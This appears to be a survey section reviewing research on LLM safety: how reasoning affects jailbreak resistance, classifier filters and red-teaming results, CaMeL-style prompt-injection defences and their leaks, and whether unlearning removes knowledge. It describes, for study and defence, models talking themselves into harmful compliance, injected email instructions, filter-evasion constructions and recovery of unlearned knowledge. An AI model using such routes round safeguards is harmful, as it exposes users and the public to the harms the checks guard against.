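Other studies found that reasoning makes models less safe. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 52.0% for safety with reasoning on and 75.6% with it off. The proposed explanation is that every reasoning step gives an attacker another chance to persuade the model, whereas OpenAI's rationale is that every step gives the model another chance to notice the attack. Both explanations are plausible, but neither predicts which effect will be larger in a new model.

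Reasoning can also weaken refusals without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined models trained to reason on harmless mathematics and programming problems. Fewer than 5% of harmful requests succeeded before this training, and between 60% and 95% succeeded afterwards. The models could still recognise harm, and classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked, but they often justified helping in their reasoning. Asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

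Yong and Bach tested whether these self-justifying sentences contributed to the failure. They took 102 cases from one model, s1.1-7B, and regenerated each sentence until it no longer made an excuse, keeping the earlier reasoning unchanged. They then measured activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seemed. The original sentences raised the compliance activation by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm activation by 2.9. The replacements changed both by 0.2 or less. When they strengthened the perceived-harm direction right after an excuse, the model refused more often.

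This is strong evidence for a mechanism behind the failure, though excuses appeared in only some of the unsafe cases. Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised the refusal rate above 95%, but about 37% of the repaired model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning. The repair made the model less compliant overall, so the excuses usually no longer led to a harmful answer.

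### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to tell refusals from ordinary answers and applied it at each token of models' reasoning about harmful requests. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and then stayed about as high as in well-aligned ones. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where fixed markers close the reasoning, and the model complied. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

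The probe may have detected a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Its training examples of refusals all answered harmful requests, while its other examples were ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to tell them apart by subject alone. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

The interventions are more convincing. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of heads that lowered the refusal score at the cliff. When they switched off 3% of heads, attack success in two of the models they tested fell from between 19% and 38% to below 10%. They acknowledge that switching off heads can harm other abilities and that a model may compensate for the loss.

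Researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. Retraining on the 700 examples with the largest drop, out of about 40,000, reduced attack success to between 3% and 6%, compared with 1% to 2.5% for the full set. A developer who knows where a model stops refusing can therefore fix the problem with much less data. Although the cliff explains why some models fail, it doesn't explain why reasoning protects others.

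### An outcome visible at the first token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, Princeton, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models deliberate about safety. It tested four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

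The researchers first trained a probe to predict refusal from the activation at the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written anything of substance. They scored the probe by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen request the model ended up refusing than to a randomly chosen one it ended up answering. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across the models, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. A similar probe that saw only the first word did little better than guessing.

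The probe's success alone doesn't show that the reasoning is useless. Some requests are so clear that they require no deliberation. A probe could also predict an outcome that depended entirely on the reasoning, as long as similar requests reliably led to the same conclusion. Ri and colleagues therefore also tested what the reasoning contributed.

They sampled eight chains of thought per request, cut each off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of those eight answers are refusals, the variance for that cut is

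4q(1 − q)

The variance for a single chain is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals and one harmful answer, it is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. The continuation variance is the average of these values over all chains cut at the same point. If six of a request's eight chains give unanimous answers and the other two split seven to one, the average is about 0.11. Deciding each answer by a coin toss would give 0.875 on average, rather than 1, because eight tosses seldom split evenly. The continuation variance was below 0.2 for all four models after 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further as the reasoning continued.

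This measure can miss a change in a model's decision. If a model always complied after 20% of its reasoning and always refused at the end, the variance would be 0 at both points. So Ri and colleagues also compared answers with reasoning switched on and off, sampling 32 answers per request in each mode. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more requests of both kinds and made the other three models comply more. Forcing the models to reason past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

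They also looked for sentences where the reasoning swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of chains contained a swing. For each swing, they sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of answers already had the same outcome. The swings that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the reasoning had swung, so these models do occasionally deliberate.

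### Attempts to add deliberation

Ri and colleagues then tested nine safeguards meant to make models reason more about safety. Three insert reminders or checks while the model reasons, and six retrain it. The table gives some of the larger changes.

| Model | Safeguard | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | SafePath: a sentence about safety at the start of the reasoning | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
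| Phi-4-Reasoning | SafeRemind: reminders during the reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe: training on the model's own safety reasoning | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1: training on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

Most of the safeguards that lowered attack success did so by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. The inserted reminders also made the reasoning less deliberative, with fewer swings or fewer effective swings in 22 of 24 comparisons.

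Training on STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B answer far more harmful requests, but lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of answering them from 86.9% to 41.0%. Yong and Bach also repaired their model with 50 examples from STAR-1. A developer who doesn't know why the data help one model and harm another can't predict how they will affect a third.

### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different tasks. Longer reasoning helped when the prompt contained an explicit rule, as in the arithmetic and prompt injection tests, and when the model had to work out a hidden purpose. It helped much less when the model faced an openly harmful request and only had to decide whether to refuse. Zaremba and colleagues and Wu and colleagues each found both patterns, consistent with the Princeton results.

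The models also differ in how they learned to reason. OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason about its safety rules, while many of the open models learned to reason mainly from mathematics and code. Yin and colleagues found the refusal cliff only in poorly aligned models, and found little or no cliff in Phi and Qwen3 models, two of the families the Princeton researchers studied. The outcome may therefore be fixed early in some models, while others lose their refusal at the end of their reasoning.

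Evidence still conflicts on whether reasoning improves the strongest models' decisions about harmful requests. Attackers needed more attempts against o1-preview when it reasoned at the highest level, which suggests that reasoning helps. But the published results don't include refusals of harmless requests, so o1-preview may simply have become more cautious. The Princeton study tested both harmful and harmless requests, but only on models with at most about 20 billion weights. Reasoning doesn't always help larger models judge text, either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models detected prompt attacks no better when they reasoned briefly first.

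An experiment on a frontier model could settle much of this. Researchers would test the model at several levels of reasoning on harmful requests, similar but harmless ones, and tasks with planted instructions. They would develop a new adaptive attack for each level, because an attack developed against short reasoning may not be the best one against long reasoning.

They would then replace each sentence in the reasoning that recalls or applies a safety rule with a neutral sentence of the same length, and let the model finish. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time at low effort and 5% at high effort. If the replacement raises the high-effort rate to nearly 30%, the protection depends on reasoning about the rules. If the rate stays near 5%, the protection comes from something else, such as the extra computation or a decision the model reached earlier.

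Researchers could test whether the model decides early by copying its activations at the first reasoning token from a request it refused into one it answered. If the model now refuses regardless of what it writes next, the outcome was largely settled at that token. If it usually reasons its way back to its original answer, the later reasoning matters. A result that also held for new attacks would either give OpenAI's rationale a tested mechanism or refute it. The experiment needs the full chain of thought and the ability to change activations, so for most frontier models only the developer could run it.

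## Filters, and designs that limit what an input can do

Refusal training and reasoning both rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. A filter instead uses a classifier to score how likely each text is to be harmful, and blocks the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold the developer sets.

### Missed harms and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000, or 100, are harmful. This rate and the filter's error rates in the table are illustrative assumptions.

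| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 49,995 (5%) | 0.2% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 4,000 (0.4%) | 2.3% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 500 (0.05%) | 14% |

If r is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, the last column is

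rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Because r is so small, most blocked requests are harmless at all three thresholds. A developer who closed accounts after a single blocked request would mostly punish innocent users.

Of the two error rates, f is also easier to measure reliably. A developer can measure it on ordinary traffic, since few users are trying to change it, but a measured value of c holds only for the attacks that the testers used.

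### Training data from written rules

Anthropic used artificial examples to train filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The process, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones.

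A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates them, rewords them and adds known jailbreaks. Anthropic fine-tunes smaller or similar models on the results and on harmless text from other sources. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. One filter reads the input. Another reads the answer as the model writes it, predicts after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop it partway.

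Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. For the first, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, defined here as one attack that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for practical use.

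The second version used smaller classifiers and different rules, which covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by just 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, but the thousands of hours of human red-teaming were spent on the first version. The red-teaming results and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems.

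There is good evidence that the filters made a difference. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts with parts of the system switched off. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input filter lowered the rate to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The rates without filters were low, probably because attackers had softened many of the questions to get past the filters.

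The red-teaming also exposed an error in the simplest part of the system, the software that should stop an answer once a filter flags it. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found this error.

### Judging an answer together with its question

The original output filter checked only the answer, and attackers exploited the fact that some harmful answers look innocent without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the question.

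This used 50% more compute than the separate filters, so they added a first classifier that needed less. It read every exchange and passed on anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Because it did not block anything itself, it could raise many false alarms without annoying users. Reading every exchange still took about 77% of the compute. In the final system, a linear probe on the protected model's own activations replaced the first classifier and passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

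| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone.

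The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the separate filters, attackers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between some of the tests.

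A reward programme also tests a system only against the attackers who join. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort. Other filters have done worse. Adaptive attackers have got past several commercial and open detectors, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

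The exchange classifier has a plausible rationale, since it corrects a known blind spot. But it was also a larger model than the output filter it replaced, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that correction. Running the same classifier on the same attacks with and without the question would show how much the question contributes.

### Probes as filters

A probe adds little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

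At each token t, the probe computes a score from the activations of all layers. During training, it averages this score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. Another difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while a harmful exchange may begin with harmless text. The training therefore multiplies the error at each token by a weight that depends on the averaged score z̄ₜ:

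exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

If the averaged scores at three points are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, nearly as low as against a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests they make different mistakes. But these were static tests, and the researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same data they reported results on, though equal weights did almost as well.

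Whether a successful probe counts as a mechanism depends on what it is supposed to explain. The system's design explains why an exchange with a high score is blocked, but not why a harmful exchange should get a high score even when the attack is new. Like any probe, this one may detect something that merely accompanies harm. Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which would happen if it were partly detecting the subject matter.

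Unlike a probe used to explain refusal, a probe used as a filter can work even if the model doesn't use the probed information to decide whether to refuse. It is enough that writing a harmful answer requires that information, because an attacker who suppressed it would then also spoil the answer. Experiments by Chua and colleagues give some reason to hope that this is the case, since the harmfulness signal in Llama-3.1-8B returned once the model began a harmful answer, even after a successful jailbreak.

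So far, the evidence for the probe's robustness is observation and an untested rationale. Researchers could test the rationale by lowering the activations along the probe's direction while an unprotected model answers forbidden questions. If the answers lose their harmful detail as the score falls, including on new subjects and under new attacks, the probe has a tested mechanism. If the answers stay just as detailed, an attacker may be able to evade the probe and still get all the harmful detail.

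### What theory says about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a long, fixed time to open. In the version they use, opening it means squaring a number r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n:

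r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who knows the two prime numbers whose product is n can take a shortcut. Suppose n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver without the primes squares ten times and gets 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get 2^4 = 16 immediately. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows how to find them from n in a reasonable time.

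Ball and colleagues construct a model that checks every prompt for such a puzzle, solves any it finds and follows the request hidden inside. The attacker knows the primes and can make these prompts with little computation. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also requires a large variety of harmless prompts, so that an attacker can hide something among them. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, a similar result holds even for filters that run at least as long as the model.

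A further theorem covers output filters, including ones with more computing time than the model, but it defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in an answer. An answer that openly gives weapons instructions is much closer to that case.

The theorems prove that there are models no fast external prompt filter can protect, so a safety claim has to depend on facts about the particular model. They don't show that Anthropic's filters must fail, or how often they will. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which goes further than their proof. They concede that the model they construct is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones. In 2016, for example, someone used a flaw once considered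 theoretical to steal over $60 million through Ethereum contracts. Probes fall outside the theorems because they read the model's internals, but whether a reliable probe exists remains an open question.

### CaMeL, a guarantee by construction

Some designs limit what planted text can cause, whether or not anyone detects it. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It protects against prompt injection in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a bank account.

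*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with an example. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. One language model, the planner, receives only this request and writes a program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.

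An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted. A second language model, the reader, extracts the address. The reader has no tools, and the interpreter accepts only an email address from it. Since the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as untrusted too. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the assistant can ask the user for approval.

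Now suppose the email contains planted text instructing the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never receives this text, and the reader cannot forward anything. The planted text might still make the reader return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models would not prevent that, but the policy check does, unless the user approves the address.

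Planted text cannot add a step to the plan or change its order, and a value from an untrusted source cannot reach a tool whose policy forbids it. Both guarantees hold however persuasive the text is, as long as the interpreter works correctly, the labels are right, and the policies forbid what they should.

The guarantees do not ensure that what the reader returns is true. An email could still make it produce a false summary, which the assistant would show to the user. The guarantees also do not help if the user tires of approval requests and accepts a bad one. Narisetty and colleagues add that a user who pastes in someone else's text makes the labels wrong from the start, because the system trusts whatever the user enters. For the same reason, CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, so it cannot replace a filter that blocks weapons instructions.

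### Gaps in the assumptions

An attacker can take control without changing the plan if the plan includes following instructions in a file. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With policy checks switched off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained, and two attacks succeeded.

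Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in how CaMeL tracks secret information. When a step that depends on a secret changes a variable, CaMeL labels that variable as secret. If the step does not run, the variable keeps its old value and public label, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. The other leak comes from the software around the interpreter, which retries after a failure without tracking what the failure revealed. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

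These are faults in one implementation, and developers can fix them. But CaMeL had no formal proof, and its designers called formalisation a crucial direction for further work.

### The cost in completed tasks

According to its designers' figures, reported by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, and no injection within its threat model succeeded.

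The reruns by Garby and colleagues show a much larger loss on the banking tasks. They ran CaMeL on 16 tasks, three times each, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with policy checks off and 18 with them on. The sample is small and covers only one part of the benchmark, but a second model showed a similar drop, from 34 to 18. Many ordinary tasks, such as paying the amount on a bill, require an agent to act on untrusted information, and a strict policy blocks those too.

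Fixing the plan in advance provides much of the protection by itself. In 97 of the banking test's 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that a normal plan for the task would never use, and a fixed plan is generally enough to stop these. The policy checks matter for the other 47, where the plan already contains the steps an attacker needs.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and the system hides a tool result from the planner only when seeing it would restrict what the planner may do next. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it ran with suitable policies, but some practical attacks worked when the policy checks were off, so here too separating the planner from the data was not enough by itself.

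The loss of performance is greatest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to write a complete plan without seeing the screen, so the plan must cover everything that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, handled this by having the planner write long plans with many branches. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and with a single attempt it falls to 28%.

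Planted text could not add actions to these plans, but false information on the screen could make the agent take the wrong branch. In one demonstration, it followed an advertisement to an attacker's website. A policy is hard to write because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen. The researchers tried to catch such deception by checking the screen against the page's code and by asking a second model. Attacks got past both checks, so this part of the protection again relied only on detection.

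### Proofs and earlier checks

Several designs from 2026 replace trust in the implementation with proof or earlier checking. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter with machine-checked security theorems. By the main theorem, secret inputs cannot affect public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. This holds for every program the agent can write, provided the tools label their data correctly.

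Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its checks on, partly because Randori's planner can declare in advance that certain untrusted data are acceptable for a task. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had changed the file. A system that tracks only where data come from cannot distinguish a false bill from a real one in a file the user has chosen to trust.

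*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each step as it comes, so it may not catch a missing approval until the end of a long task. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a simplified model of all the paths it could take and checks them against rules such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the system sends that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The simplification can cause CaMeLoT to reject some safe plans, and it can't check rules that depend on actual values until the plan runs.

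*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the check into a compiler, the software that translates a program into a form a computer can run. The agent writes its actions in a restricted version of the programming language Scala, without features that could hide what a program has permission to do. The compiler rejects any program that would break the rules. Garby and colleagues report that only one of 1,926 trials in the AgentDojo benchmark counted as a successful attack, and they attribute that one to how the benchmark scores answers.

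Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines what such a guarantee can mean for an agent that is supposed to share some information. Dongol compares each agent with a reference version that has the same plan and controls but never obeys planted text. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also learn from the reference version. Suppose an assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing new, since the attacker could have obtained it by requesting a meeting. But if the assistant obeys an instruction to include a password reset code, it is not relatively secure, because the reference version would never send the code.

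Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if it permanently loses every tool that an attacker could misuse through planted text by the time it first reads untrusted text. Removing the tools even one step later makes an attack possible. The proof covers attacks that trigger single tool calls, by an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also assumes that secrets do not affect when the model follows planted instructions. The drawback is that an agent that has lost its email tool cannot reply to the message it has just read.

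User approval can preserve that ability, depending on what the approval covers. If it covers whatever email the agent sends next, planted text can make the agent send private data. If it covers only the exact text of the reply, the attacker learns nothing from the messages themselves but may still learn something from their timing. The standard does not measure usefulness, since a system that blocks every action would pass. It also does not apply to agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

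Attackers can still search for false assumptions behind a guarantee, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these designs mainly on fixed attacks. They ran an adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model helps to write. With a small open model as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent was no more successful, at 2.6%, but they used only one handwritten attack template and did not try stronger automated methods.

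## Unlearning, and models that never learned

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without its filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Unlearning could protect against attackers who do this too, because a model that contains no information about dangerous viruses is of little help with them even when it doesn't refuse.

### The usual test

To make a model unlearn a subject, developers collect a forget set of text about it and a retain set of text about other things. They retrain the model to do badly on the first and as well as before on the second, then test it. One widely used test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. Its biology and cybersecurity questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to dangerous knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25%. Developers usually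 count unlearning as successful if accuracy on WMDP falls to about 25% while the score on MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, hardly changes.

A model can beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so they left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

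### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method along with the benchmark, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It changes the model's activations at a chosen layer by minimising a loss with two parts, which Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write as

loss = α₁ E‖z_f − c·u‖² + α₂ E‖z_r − z_r⁰‖²

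Here z_f is the activation for text from the forget set, u is a fixed random direction of length 1, and c sets how far to push along that direction. In the second part, z_r is the activation for text from the retain set, and z_r⁰ is the original model's activation for the same text. E is the average over the examples, and α₁ and α₂ balance the two parts.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8), and c is 10. The target for all forget text is (6, 8). An activation of (3, 1) adds 3² + 7² = 58 to the first part of the loss, and training lowers this by moving the activation toward (6, 8), whatever the text was about. If an activation for retain text drifts from (2, 4) to (2, 5), it adds 1 to the second part, so training pushes it back toward (2, 4). By the end of training, later layers receive nearly the same numbers for every text on the unwanted subject and nearly the usual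 numbers for everything else.

The method does very well on the usual test. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied a close variant to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

### Removal or concealment

A score of 25.6% fits two hypotheses. The retraining may have removed the knowledge from the weights, or the weights may still contain it but the model can no longer use it because the activations that would normally retrieve it now point in a different direction. RMU's loss doesn't distinguish between the two, since it depends only on activations at one layer.

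Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, the model would have read different text and ended up with slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody could work out from the final weights which of the two years the original model had learned. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning process, the mutual information between the answer and the final weights is zero:

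I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so researchers need an indirect test. Probes are a poor one because they can only detect what the model has computed for a particular input, and a fact that stays in the weights without being retrieved may leave no trace in the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes detect little hazardous knowledge in the activations of RMU models, yet jailbreaks can still extract it.

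Relearning is a more promising test, because a model in which the knowledge is only hidden should recover it quickly when retrained. But if researchers retrain a model on the facts they later ask about, it may have learned them again. Counting the training steps doesn't help much unless they also know how many a model that never learned the facts would need.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

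Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to two groups of facts, T and V, then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, so retraining on T can't teach the model the facts in V. But it may undo whatever was hiding both groups. If accuracy on V recovers, the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

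They tested this mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V for each dataset. Besides RMU, they tried gradient difference, which trains the model to make the forget text less likely, and a method that trains it on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced performance on the retain set by at most 5%. Their measure was the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

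For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. But a model without that knowledge would still score above zero by guessing. If the original model gets 60% and guessing gets 25%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. In that case, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%, which restores about 79% of the original model's lead over guessing.

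A control supports the assumption that retraining on the facts in T does not teach the held-out facts in V. Deeb and Roger invented birth years for random names and retrained a model on some of them. The model had never seen any of these facts before, and its accuracy on the held-out names reached at most 31.2%. The main result also held under more aggressive unlearning. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

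Results were different when researchers taught the model the invented birth years in a short extra round of training and then had it unlearn them. Recovery rates for two of the three methods were below 35%. Freshly taught facts are convenient for tests, but they can make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

The test can show that a method failed to remove facts from a model, but not that it succeeded. If the method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on the facts in T might not recover those in V. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill improves the others.

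### Forgetting that lasts and forgetting that doesn't

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort unlearning by whether retraining reverses it and whether it also destroys other abilities. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible and limited to the target, but most of the paper's experiments on two models with 6 and 7 billion weights did not produce it.

Xu and colleagues found that forgetting after a single removal request was usually limited but reversible. One method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the data it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and brief retraining restored it to about 77%. After up to 100 requests in a row, some models lost nearly all their abilities but regained them after retraining. Others were permanently damaged, including in what they should have kept. Only one case of forgetting seemed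 both irreversible and limited.

Their evidence for concealment is weaker than Deeb and Roger's in one respect. For single requests they retrained on the forget set itself, so some of the recovery could be new learning. But they also compared activations before and after unlearning, and found that accuracy can collapse while the model's internal representations stay largely intact. A small change near the output is enough to ruin the answers, so low accuracy is poor evidence of removal even when the model appears to have lost everything.

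### What misdirection does to a model

If RMU works by drowning out the signal that retrieves a fact, the direction of the push shouldn't matter much. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replaced the random direction with directions representing particular concepts. Using a direction for truthfulness lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 55.7% to 25.0%, about as low as a random direction did. The model also became more truthful, gaining an average of 6.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.4 for a random direction.

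Other directions had other side effects. Zephyr-7B correctly labelled 82.5% of negative sentences before unlearning, but only 43.9% after unlearning with a direction for positive sentiment. WMDP accuracy still fell to 26.5%. The forget set was about biology and cybersecurity, not sentiment, so the push clearly affected more than the topics it targeted.

These experiments explain how misdirection can lower a score without removing any knowledge. It replaces the normal signal with a strong one, whether meaningful or not. The experiments alone do not show that the knowledge survives, but other researchers have restored it in unlearned models by removing or steering particular directions in the activations.

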